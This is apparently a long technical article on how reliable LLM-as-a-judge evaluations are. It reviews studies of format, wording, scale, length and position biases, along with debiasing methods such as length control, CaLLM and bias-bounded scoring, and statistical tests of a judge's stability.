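Many judges work from a checklist, and putting the whole checklist in one prompt is cheaper than asking about each item separately. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, measured how this affects accuracy. Two judges checked answers to medical and scientific questions against criteria written for each question, either one per call or all in one call. The researchers took the majority verdict of three stronger models as the correct label.

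Batching the criteria lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and repeatability also in seven of eight. The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, marked more criteria as met throughout the list, but the increase was much larger in the early and middle parts than near the end. GPT-OSS-20B, the larger judge, changed much less. Both judges are small by current standards, so the problem may be smaller for a leading model.

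When a judge too readily marks criteria as met, the effect on a safety test depends on the checklist's wording. The judge will miss harmful replies if the criterion is "the reply withholds the dangerous steps", and will raise false alarms if it is "the reply gives the dangerous steps".

*LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, an essay by Padolsey from the Collective Intelligence Project, reports similar effects in 2025 models. One model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when that was the only criterion, but 4 out of 5 when it scored other criteria in the same prompt. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how common the effect is. Across the models, the average clarity score was about 3.5% lower when clarity came last in the list of criteria.

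### Scoring each answer or comparing two

Comparing answers side by side can magnify the effect of an attractive feature that has nothing to do with the criterion. Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of answers from MT-Bench and found which one each judge preferred. They then told a model to make the losing answer more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing the facts. The rewritten answer won about 35% of the time when the judge compared the pair, but only 9% of the time when it scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

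In another test, both answers followed the same formatting instructions, which a program could check, so the correct verdict was a tie. The table shows each judge's results on both tests.

| Judge | Preference reversed, pairwise | Preference reversed, scores | Correct ties, pairwise | Correct ties, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
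| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

In pairwise comparisons, the judges seldom called a tie, even though the prompt offered one. When the answers did not differ in any relevant way, a confident tone could decide the result. The researchers also made the answer that broke the instructions more assertive. When that answer broke one or two of three instructions, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, while accuracy from scoring each answer separately stayed about the same.

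The formatting test is cleaner because tone doesn't affect whether an answer has three paragraphs. In the MT-Bench test, a more assertive answer may also make stronger claims, so a different verdict could be fair. Tripathi and colleagues also don't report how often the judges reverse their verdicts on identical inputs, and the judges are old models. The 35% is therefore a poor estimate for a current judge, but the gap between the formats is wide and appears in all four models.

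Scoring answers separately has the opposite weakness, because it can miss real differences. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts and found that their scores clustered near the top of the scale. On a 1–5 scale, the answer that GPT-4 preferred got the higher score in only 50.1% of pairs from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and in 16.9% from InternLM2.5 20B. Many of the other pairs were tied, and showing both answers together can help separate them.

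Comparison is the right format for choices such as which of two drafts to send or which of two similar models to deploy. It also suits qualities with no obvious fixed standard, such as how engaging a story is. It magnifies biases, as it did with apologetic answers, which makes it useful for finding them. The tester should show each pair in both orders and allow ties.

Replies judged against a pass mark need to be rated separately, because a comparison shows only which of two replies is safer, and both may be dangerous enough to fail.

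### Rewording the question

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured how often a judge's verdict depends on the phrasing of its instructions, using 880 items and 25 judges. For each item, they gave the judge two versions of the question, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and also repeated each version unchanged. They then took the judge's agreement across the two wordings and subtracted its agreement with itself on identical prompts.

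| Task | Possible answers | Agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Factual accuracy | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Preferred response | A or B | 4.5 points |
| More relevant passage | A or B | 3.4 points |

The researchers treated a loss below 2 points as too small to matter. Because models from the same company tend to share weaknesses, the researchers also did a stricter analysis that treated each company's models as related evidence. In that analysis, the losses for coherence and factual accuracy were clearly above 2 points, but the other two losses might not be. None of the 25 judges was an OpenAI model, and no person or model independently confirmed that the paired instructions called for exactly the same judgement.

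A noisy judge can look less sensitive to wording than it is. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent program instead of calling it directly, its agreement with itself on identical coherence prompts fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. Its measured loss of agreement from rewording also fell, from 20.6 points to 12.4, because there was less agreement to lose. The researchers therefore excluded judges whose agreement on identical prompts was below 90% from the averages in the table. A tester should consider a low loss from rewording together with the judge's agreement on identical prompts, and measure both in the program that will run the judge.

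Much of the instability on coherence came from its five-point scale, because a small change is more likely to alter the score when there are more scores to choose from. When the researchers combined 4 and 5 into "high" and the other scores into "low", the loss of agreement fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. That was still more than the loss for the yes/no answers on factual accuracy, but only by about a third.

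### Changing the scale, the detail or the model

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, October 2026) compared ten recent models as judges. In one experiment, the judges rated the sentiment and toxicity of about 500 sentences each, and people rated the same sentences. The researchers tried four number scales and three levels of detail in the prompt, then converted all the scores to a 1–7 scale.

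Most judges' average scores were close to the human average, with a mean gap of 0.11 points. But changing only the scale shifted a judge's average toxicity score by up to 0.93 points. The −3 to 3 scale caused most of the problem, with judges rating toxicity 0.31 points too high on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the judges treated zero as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint between harmless and extremely toxic. Without that scale, the average difference between scales was only 0.07 points.

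In a second experiment, the judges decided whether answers to 600 difficult questions matched the known solutions. Their average accuracy was 96.5%, but that figure is inflated because the researchers took most of the reference labels from near-unanimous verdicts by the same judges. More detailed prompts hardly changed accuracy but made the judges stricter. Wrong answers that a judge had accepted made up 81.3% of the errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. That change matters to a safety tester because accepting a bad answer and rejecting a good one have very different consequences.

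The choice of model also strongly affected the type of error. On 124 questions where nearly all the judges agreed, GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting correct answers, while Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong ones. Another Gemini model had written the answers, so self-preference may have contributed. Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that the model is the main source of variation. That fits the second experiment, but the scale affected toxicity scores slightly more than the model did, by an average of 0.19 points compared with 0.15.

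Other studies also find that the scale affects scores. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) reports that the scores Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models gave to summaries depended heavily on the range of numbers available. Padolsey reports that the same text received an average sexism score of 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5 and 3.17 on a scale from A to E. A meant highly sexist, so the order of the grades may have mattered as well as the change from numbers to letters.

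No scale is best for every purpose. In the checklist study, Zhang and colleagues also compared true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings lowered the larger judge's accuracy in all four of its settings but made verdicts more repeatable in seven of eight settings overall. Ratings also separated answers that had tied under true/false verdicts, which often made the ratings more useful for training.

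### Why ratings and yes/no answers disagree

A model can give inconsistent answers when a tester replaces a rating with a yes/no question. In one example from *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. A 3 is the midpoint of the scale, so whether this is a contradiction depends on the lowest rating the tester counts as "similar".

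The researchers looked for the source of such disagreements in five open models by tracing which components affected the answer when a model rated a text and when it gave a label such as yes or no. Some components, mostly in the middle and later layers, affected both kinds of answer, while others, mostly near the output, affected only one. The researchers propose that the shared components evaluate the text and the separate ones turn that evaluation into a number or a word.

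To test this, they recorded the shared components' activity while a model processed a prompt that deserved the top rating. They then copied that activity into the same model while it processed a prompt that called for a negative label, such as "No". If the shared components carry the evaluation, the label should become positive.

In Qwen2.5-7B, it did so in at least 99% of cases on four of the five tasks, and in 66% on the fifth, which used restaurant and shop reviews. The other models gave much weaker results. Llama 3.1 8B never exceeded 25%, and Gemma 3 27B reached 97% on sentence similarity but no more than about 5% on the other tasks.

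The result for Qwen2.5-7B is strong evidence that a model can use the same evaluation in both formats. The failures elsewhere may occur because the output components can't use the copied activity, as the researchers believe, or because the evaluation itself differs between formats. Other experiments in the study favour the first explanation, but the copying test alone can't distinguish between them.

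A tester can't assume that "yes" corresponds to 4 or more on a five-point scale. A company that changes its judge from yes/no answers to ratings should choose the pass mark using texts whose correct labels it knows, and measure the judge's errors in the new format.

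## Reducing the effect of presentation

The most dependable way to stop a presentation feature from affecting a rating is to remove it from the prompt. A script can delete formatting symbols or an author's name. Length and tone are harder to remove because they are tied to the content. For those features, a tester can change how the judge reaches its verdict or correct the verdict afterwards, but these methods can leave the bias in place or discard real differences in quality.

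### Before judging

The company with 300 reports could run every report through a script that strips headings, bold type and bullet symbols. This costs almost nothing, but it doesn't make the reports look the same, because a list without its bullets is still a series of short fragments. Turning the fragments into paragraphs takes a language model, which adds a call per report and may alter facts. Stripping can also run a table's columns together or remove indentation that some code depends on. Soumik recommends putting answers into a common format before comparing models, but did not test how much this reduces the preference for markdown.

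The company can also hide the name of the model, the date, earlier scores and other people's votes when they have no bearing on the rating. But a judge needs the date to decide whether advice is current, and it needs to be told when an account of an incident comes from the agent involved.

Randomising the order of two answers needs no extra calls, and position effects then tend to cancel out in a leaderboard's averages, as bundle effects do when bundles are random. Each verdict still depends on the order in which the judge saw the answers. Order swapping addresses this by running the judge once in each order and recording a tie if the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of calls, and the ties can be wrong. Soumik tested order swapping on 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. Agreement with the correct labels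 fell for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, because every tie counted as an error. In a safety test, sending conflicting verdicts to a person is better than recording them as ties.

### During judging

Asking a judge about one criterion at a time makes polished writing less likely to raise the accuracy score. In October, Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google recommends a separate judge for each criterion. This requires a call for each criterion, and any unlisted quality goes unrated. Putting all the criteria in a single prompt may achieve little. When Soumik gave judges a rubric with five criteria, their agreement with people changed by −1.0 to +2.2 points.

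A tester can also require the judge to quote the passage that meets each criterion, or to check a report's claims against the system's logs. A script can confirm that the quoted words appear in the source, and an unsupported claim should then fail even if it is stated confidently. This makes prompts longer, and the judge may reject a correct claim because the log is incomplete. The judge may also choose a quotation to justify a verdict it reached for other reasons.

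Reasoning before the verdict reduced the preference for markdown in Soumik's tests, from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it increased the preference for longer answers in four of the five judges and did not reduce it in the fifth. It also makes each call slower and more expensive.

### Why agreement can rise while a bias remains

Soumik compared nine strategies, including doing nothing. The combined method uses a rubric and step-by-step reasoning in one prompt, and runs that prompt with the answers in both orders. The table shows how often each judge matched the human verdict on 400 pairs from MT-Bench.

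| Judge | No remedy | Order swapping | Rubric | Reasoning first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The combined method raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both gains remain significant after correction for multiple tests. Llama's gain of 4.5 points does not remain significant after that correction. The changes for GPT-4o (+0.7) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (−0.5) were too small to distinguish from chance. On LLMBar, the same method reduced Llama's agreement from 66.5% to 53.5%, so a method that improves agreement on ordinary pairs can lower it when one answer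 is clearly better.

The preference for markdown barely changed under the combined method, falling from +0.76 to +0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and rising from +0.68 to +0.73 for Claude Sonnet 4, the judge with the largest gain in agreement. Order swapping can't remove this preference because an answer keeps its formatting in both positions, so a judge that picks the formatted answer twice appears consistent.

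Part of the gain in agreement came from ties. The human graders called a tie on 97 of the 400 pairs, so a judge that never calls one can't agree with them more than 76% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash called 17 ties without a remedy and 65 with the combined method. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 98 ties to 50, so its gain must have come largely from choosing the better answer more often. That is a real improvement, but detecting mistakes better makes no difference in the markdown test, where both answers have the same content. Agreement can also rise because the judge has become more biased, if the human graders favour the same feature.

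### A second model that checks the verdict

Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, trained a separate model to detect biased verdicts. They altered questions to push a judge towards the wrong answer, for example by shortening the right answer or falsely claiming that a majority favoured the wrong one. A verdict counted as biased if the judge was right before the change and wrong after it. A larger model wrote an analysis of each case, and the researchers trained the detector on the roughly 1,670 analyses that reached the correct conclusion.

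The detector checks the judge's verdict for bias. If it finds any, the judge receives the detector's analysis and decides again. This cycle repeats until the detector finds no bias or the cycle reaches a set limit. With the 8-billion-parameter detector, the accuracy of eight judges rose by an average of 18.5 points. By comparison, telling Llama 3.1 70B to avoid the four biases changed its results by less than 3 points on any of them.

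Most of that average comes from the length test, where accuracy rose by 37.2 points. The correct answer in that test was a bare number, about two tokens long, while the wrong answer had about 139 tokens of working, so the two differed in content as well as length. The detector may also have helped by solving the problem. GPT-4o's accuracy on this test was 71.6% alone, 76.4% when it was told only whether its verdict was biased, and 91.2% when it was given the full analysis.

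Results on existing benchmarks were more modest. For length, the 8-billion-parameter detector raised average accuracy by 1.0 point on LLMBar and 2.1 on JudgeBench, and a 14-billion-parameter version raised it by 11.1 and 6.8 points. The smaller detector also made some judges worse, lowering Llama 3.1 405B from 80.7% to 74.1% on JudgeBench. Larger judges more often kept their original verdicts. The detector adds about 1.5 seconds and a quarter of a cent per verdict. It has no formal guarantee, so whether to use it depends on how well it works on the tester's own material.

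### Averaging over versions and judges

If the company has each report rewritten both as prose and as a list and averages the two scores, the result no longer depends much on which format the agent chose. Each version requires a rewrite and a call to the judge, and any error in the rewriting affects the score. For safety verdicts, the company could instead flag a report if the judge marks any version as unsafe, which will catch more unsafe reports but also raise more false alarms.

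Averaging over different judges reduces bias if their errors differ. Nearly all of the five judges in Soumik's markdown test were biased in the same direction, and their average bias was +0.53. A panel of all five would be less biased than either Gemini model but much more biased than GPT-4o alone, which had a bias of +0.10.

*Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a larger panel isn't always more accurate. Ten judges rated whether answers were supported by the documents provided, and the researchers measured agreement with human rankings on a scale where 1 is perfect. A plain average of all ten judges scored 0.58, below the best single judge at 0.63. Weighting the judges by a regression on human scores raised agreement to 0.65, and choosing a panel for each item, based on which judges were likely to be reliable on that kind of text, raised it to 0.68. The last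 two methods need human ratings to learn from, and the item-by-item method carried over only partly to new subjects.

### Length-controlled scoring

Statistical adjustment leaves the judge alone and changes the calculation that follows. The best-known example is the 2024 version of AlpacaEval, a leaderboard on which GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with answers from a baseline model. Models could climb it by writing more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore estimated what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long:

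1. Record the judge's preference on each instruction and the difference in length between the two answers.
2. Divide the difference by its standard deviation and flatten large values, so that the tenth extra paragraph counts for much less than the first.
3. Fit a logistic model, which predicts the chance of winning from a sum of terms:

   log-odds of winning = model quality + *b* × length difference + question difficulty

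4. Set the length difference to zero, predict the chance of winning on each instruction, and average the predictions.

Suppose the quality term is 0.4, *b* is 0.8, and an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, a difference that flattening reduces to 0.76. Ignoring question difficulty, the log-odds of winning are 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.76, or about 1.01, which means a 73% chance. Setting the length difference to zero leaves log-odds of 0.4, or a 60% chance.

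The adjustment made AlpacaEval harder to game. When the researchers told the baseline model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the adjustment and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The leaderboard's correlation with Chatbot Arena's human rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, although the gain could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

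The adjustment reduced the variation less for other models. Claude 2.1's win rate varied by 15.2 points before adjustment and 12.1 points after, possibly because its concise answers left out something useful. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also found that changing the length instructions could move a model's adjusted win rate from 23% to 29%.

The adjustment also created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters and left the good ones whole. The regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length, so the adjustment raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty that keeps the length term small reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the unadjusted figure.

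### When better answers need more space

Length control assumes that the length term measures only the judge's preference for length. That fails when longer answers win because they are better. Suppose a judge has no length bias at all, and a model competes with a baseline on 200 questions:

| Questions | Model's answer | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Longer, because it includes a necessary step that the baseline omits | 80% |
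| 100 | Same length and quality as the baseline's | 50% |

The model's win rate is 65%. A logistic model with terms for quality and length fits these figures exactly when the quality term is zero and the length term accounts for the whole advantage. Setting the length difference to zero then gives a predicted win rate of 50% on every question. This adjustment removes 15 points that came from better answers. A penalty on the length term would restore some of those points.

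Matched versions give a better estimate. If the tester lengthens answers without adding information, the judge in this example shows no preference, so *b* is zero and the win rate stays at 65%. The estimate depends on how well the versions are matched, but it separates the effect of padding from the effect of useful content.

### How leaderboards adjust for style now

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, faces the same problem with its human votes. In August 2024, LMSYS, the organisation that then ran it, published a method that adds terms for length and the numbers of headings, bold elements and lists to the regression behind the rankings (LMSYS, 2024). *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) reported that length had by far the largest effect. After adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The paper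 also warned that length and quality can increase together, as when a model explains its reasoning step by step. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) later extended the method to emotional tone.

The adjustments have since become more specific. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the search leaderboard went back to an unadjusted default ranking in August 2025, because style affected its votes differently from votes on ordinary chat. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary conversations. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each effect. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, from September 2025, describes a ranking that adjusts for length, markdown and loading time. None of these adjustments changes an individual verdict,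 so they help little in deciding whether a particular reply is safe.

### Bias-bounded evaluation

Two recent methods come with mathematical guarantees. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) limits how far scores can move when presentation changes. The tester randomly changes the presentation of single items in a fixed set and measures the root-mean-square change in the scores, Δ. The method then pulls all the scores towards a central value and adds a little random noise.

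The guarantee is that a random change of the same kind will move the final scores by more than a chosen tolerance τ with a probability of at most δ. The standard version of the method requires

Δ < τ × √(δ/2)

With a tolerance of 0.5 points and a probability of 1%, Δ must be below about 0.035. If restyling a report typically moves its score by 0.7 points, the method must shrink these differences to less than a twentieth of their original size.

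The reduction in Δ comes from shrinking the scores. The theorem sets only a maximum for the noise, so a tiny amount satisfies it. But shrinking reduces real differences between reports by the same proportion as differences caused by presentation, and it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. If the pass mark moves with the scores, a report that failed because of its style still fails. The guarantee therefore limits how much scores change without limiting the number of wrong verdicts.

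It also holds only for the fixed set of items, and only for the kind of change tested or other changes with effects no larger. It assumes that the judge always gives the same input the same score and that Δ is known, although in practice the tester estimates Δ from a sample. On a benchmark of 500 prompts with four judges, the adjusted scores correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings. The method therefore preserved much of the original information, which would include any bias in the rankings.

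### The CaLLM judge

*A CALLM JUDGE IS A BETTER JUDGE* (2026) uses human verdicts to correct a judge's confidence. In pairwise judging, a judge can estimate the probability that people would prefer the first answer. Suppose it estimates 60% for a group of pairs in which the first answer is longer, but people choose the first answer in only 45% of them. The judge is then overconfident about long answers, and lowering its estimate to 45% also changes its verdict to the second answer.

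CaLLM makes such corrections for many groups at once, without anyone having to name the biases in advance. It converts each pair of answers into a list of numbers that represents how they differ, and adds the judge's confidence. An algorithm then searches for regions where the confidence doesn't match human verdicts, and corrects the mismatch.

The guarantee is that the remaining bias in a group is small if the correction worked well on the data and the numbers capture either the judge's errors or membership of the group. For a subtle feature of tone, the numbers may capture neither, and the bias can then remain. If the tester names a feature, such as which answer is longer, the algorithm can use group membership directly, and this source of error disappears. The guarantee is weaker for rare groups. A separate result is that accuracy will rise if the corrected confidence on the reversed verdicts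 is far enough from 50% to outweigh the remaining calibration error.

In tests on five datasets, CaLLM had the lowest error in 11 of 14 combinations of dataset and bias. It typically reduced length-related error by about 60%, compared with at most 22% for the other methods, including length control. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 points. Naming the features reduced length-related error by about a further third.

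All of this depends on human labels from the same kind of material. CaLLM treats the human preference as correct, so if people also favour long answers, it will keep that bias. In the dataset with safety-related prompts, the labels marked the more helpful answer, which may not be the safer one. The method also works only for comparisons between two answers, so the company with 300 separate safe-or-unsafe verdicts couldn't use it without changes.

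### Choosing a remedy and rechecking the judge

1. Measure the effect on matched versions, and decide whether the feature should count towards the rating. If it should, or if it has no practical effect, leave it alone.
2. If a script can remove the feature without changing the facts, remove it.
3. If the effect comes from order or neighbouring items, use both orders or several random bundles.
4. For length and tone, try narrower criteria, required evidence and reasoning before the verdict.
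5. If a bias remains and there are enough human labels, consider a correction such as CaLLM. Keep length control for comparing models' averages.
6. Recheck the judge on new matched versions, with the prompt and settings it will actually use.

The new versions should be made from reports that weren't used to choose the remedy, preferably by a different rewriting model. The company should measure the noise floor, flip rate and signed bias again for every feature on its list, because reducing the effect of one feature can increase the effect of another, as reasoning did with length.

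A test of a remedy should also compare the judge with experts on reports whose correct labels are known, because a remedy can make ratings steadier by making the judge less responsive to real faults. According to Lagonsin, Google recommends measures of agreement that correct for chance. If 95 of 100 reports are safe, a judge that marks them all as safe agrees with the experts 95% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement is zero.

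## What it shows when a judge passes a stability test

A judge passes a stability test when changing one presentation feature moves its ratings by less than a stated amount. The ratings may still be wrong, as long as they are about equally wrong for every version. Suppose the company from the earlier examples repeats its formatting test on 3,000 reports and the judge passes. It can then conclude:

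> With this version of the judge, this prompt and these settings, rewriting reports like these as bullet points changes the share marked safe by less than 2 percentage points.

Passing a stability test doesn't show that a judge will stay stable with a warmer tone, a different kind of report or a new prompt. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) count even the program that reads the verdict as part of the judge. One model they tested wrapped 211 of its 612 verdicts in code-formatting marks, and their program rejected those verdicts. A more lenient program would have accepted them and might have produced a different test result.

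### Stable judges can be wrong

A judge that marks every report as safe passes every stability test and misses every unsafe report.

| | Usually right | Often wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | Flags the same unsafe reports in either format | Marks every report as safe |
| **Unstable** | Is right on 96% of reports in paragraphs and 90% in bullet points | Flags long reports and passes short ones, whatever they describe |

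A stability test can only distinguish between the rows of this table. To distinguish between the columns, you need reports whose correct labels are known, or edits that should change the verdict.

Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on edited scientific claims. The judges rated whether each claim went further than its evidence. Three annotators confirmed which edits made a claim go too far, such as removing a hedge, and which did not, such as reordering clauses. The researchers compared the judges at cut-offs where each kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits.

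On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. Llama 4 Scout tied for the most stable judge, at 97.9%, but was the least responsive to edits that should have changed its verdict, at 9.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most responsive, at 56.1%. The responsiveness figures may understate how much the edits affected the judges' scores, because a judge can lower its score without crossing the cut-off.

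### What a failed test proves

A failed test supports a firmer conclusion than a pass. If two versions of a report deserve the same verdict and the judge marks one safe and the other unsafe, one verdict must be wrong. In the earlier example, the judge saw two versions of each of 300 reports and changed its verdict on 30 of them, so at least 30 of its 600 verdicts were wrong, an error rate of at least 5%. Few changed verdicts would not show that errors are rare, because a judge that never changes its verdict could be wrong every time.

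The company can find this fault without knowing any correct labels. Software testers call this approach metamorphic testing, which means checking whether the outputs for related inputs are related as they should be. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) recommends it for systems built on language models because enough labelled answers are rarely available. The same relation can be applied to many inputs, which is how *LLMORPH* (2026) automates the tests. A test takes some rewriting and a few hundred extra calls to the judge, whereas labels require experts to read the reports.

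What a stability test proves depends on whether the versions it compares really match. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that a large share of 937 apparent faults turned out to be false alarms when checked by hand.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the company decides in advance to tolerate a shift of up to 2 points in either direction. It runs a small test and a large one, and the estimated shift is 0.5 points in both.

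| | Small test | Large test |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated shift | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 90% interval | −3.5 to 4.5 | −0.7 to 1.7 |
| p-value against no shift | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| p-value against a shift of +2 or more | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| p-value against a shift of −2 or less | 0.15 | <0.001 |
| Conclusion | Open | Pass |

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out a shift of exactly zero. The data from these two tests don't, so both results are "no significant difference". But the small test's data are also compatible with a shift of 4 points, twice the tolerance. A test with very few reports would almost never show a significant difference, however unstable the judge.

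An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the shift is at least as large as the tolerance, and the judge passes only if the data rule that out in both directions. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), tests separately against a shift of +2 or more and a shift of −2 or less. The judge passes if both p-values are below 0.05, which means the whole 90% interval lies between −2 and 2. So a judge with an interval of 0.6 to 1.4 also passes, although its shift differs significantly from zero.

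The choice of tolerance needs a reason. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) sets it at 3 points on a 100-point scale, because that is about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation and less than the typical disagreement between human raters. A safety tester might start from how many extra unsafe reports the company could accept missing.

Choosing the tolerance after seeing the data makes the result weaker. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest range that each result fits inside, but claims only to have ruled out larger effects. In one comparison, the estimate was −0.08 standard deviations, but the data ruled out only effects of 0.43 or more, and the study calls that result inconclusive.

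Narrow tolerances require many reports. If the true shift is zero, the number needed for an 80% chance of passing is roughly

n = 8.56 × flip rate ÷ tolerance²

With a flip rate of 10% and a tolerance of 2 points, the test needs 8.56 × 0.10 ÷ 0.02², or about 2,140 reports. Halving the tolerance quadruples that number. The earlier test, in which 15 of 300 reports changed in each direction, would not pass. Its estimated shift was zero, but its 90% interval of −3 to 3 points was wider than the 2-point tolerance allows.

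*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses a similar formula with 6.18 in place of 8.56, which gives about 1,550 reports. But that formula allows for a chance failure in only one of the two directions, so the chance of passing with 1,550 reports is closer to 60% than to the stated 80%.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

The 15 changes in each direction might not be random. Suppose half of the 300 reports are about software and half are about finance. If all 15 changes towards "safe" are in software reports and all 15 towards "unsafe" are in finance reports, bullet points shift the verdicts by 10 points in each group, but in opposite directions, so the average shift is still zero. Collecting more reports would make the mistake worse, because with 3,000 reports and the same pattern, the interval would narrow to about ±1 point and the judge would pass.

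GPT-4o's opposite preferences for markdown on factual questions and creative writing are an example of cancellation in a judge. Singh found similar cancellation between two compressed versions of one language model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their accuracy differed by only 0.58 points, but 9.1% of answers changed from right to wrong between the versions and 8.5% changed from wrong to right.

The company should therefore choose in advance which kinds of report it cares about and run a separate equivalence test on each. Each kind needs about as many reports as a single test of the whole set would, so testing four kinds takes about four times as many reports.

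Leaderboards can hide inconsistency in a similar way. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four judges score answers on five criteria and give an overall verdict. The criterion scores left between 26% and about 90% of the variation in the overall verdicts unexplained, depending on the judge. After the researchers converted the verdicts to Elo-style ratings, as leaderboards do, almost none of the variation remained unexplained, even though the individual verdicts were as inconsistent as before.

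### Identical pairs and useful choices

Dark current is the small signal that a light sensor produces in complete darkness. Usami and colleagues use the term for a judge that prefers one of two identical answers. They ran two tests on 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that marks some answers to each question as better than others:

- In the identical-pair test, the judge saw the better answer twice, so the only correct verdict was a tie.
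- In the usefulness test, it saw the better answer beside a worse one of similar length and had to pick the better one. A tie counted as a failure.

To pass, a judge had to show with 95% confidence that it preferred one of two identical answers less than 5% of the time, and that it picked the better answer at least 75% of the time. Under the neutral prompt, the judge had to decide which answer was better, and under the strict prompt, it had to call a tie unless one answer had a material advantage.

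| Judge | Prompt | Preferences in 102 identical pairs | Better answer chosen (lower bound) | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | Neutral | 0 | 82.4% (77.9%) | Both |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Strict | 0 | 58.8% (53.9%) | Identical pairs only |
| Qwen3.6 35B | Neutral | 0 | 87.3% (83.3%) | Both |
| Qwen3.6 35B | Strict | 0 | 79.4% (74.5%) | Identical pairs only |
| Qwen3.8 | Neutral | 0 | 90.7% (86.8%) | Both |
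| Qwen3.8 | Strict | 0 | 89.7% (85.8%) | Both |
| gpt-oss-120b | Neutral | 2 | 89.2% (85.3%) | Usefulness only |
| gpt-oss-120b | Strict | 0 | 86.8% (82.4%) | Both |

A judge that always called a tie would pass the identical-pair test perfectly but be useless. Qwen2.5 32B shows this gap between passing and being useful most clearly. Switching it from the neutral prompt to the strict one cut its wrong choices from 35 to 16 out of 204, but raised its ties from 1 to 67.

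The other two splits are near misses. Qwen3.6 35B fell half a point short of the threshold, and gpt-oss-120b would have passed with one preference instead of two. Both had too little evidence for a pass, which does not by itself show a fault.

Passing on identical pairs is also weak evidence of how a judge will treat matched versions. In a smaller experiment by Usami and colleagues, three older judges called a tie on all 40 identical pairs of ordinary text. When the two answers met the same checklist in different words, Llama 3.1 8B picked a winner every time, Qwen2.5 14B 99% of the time and Qwen2.5 32B 26% of the time. Llama favoured the same position in both orders on 58 of the 60 pairs, so a real difference in quality can't explain those choices.

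A judge can pass overall and still do poorly on one type of question, so its results need to be broken down by type. In a larger run, Qwen3.5 35B passed both tests on 485 new questions. With the strict prompt, it chose the better answer 80% of the time overall, but the rate was only 38% on questions that tested whether an answer followed precise instructions, compared with 88% on the rest.

### Steadier verdicts and better decisions

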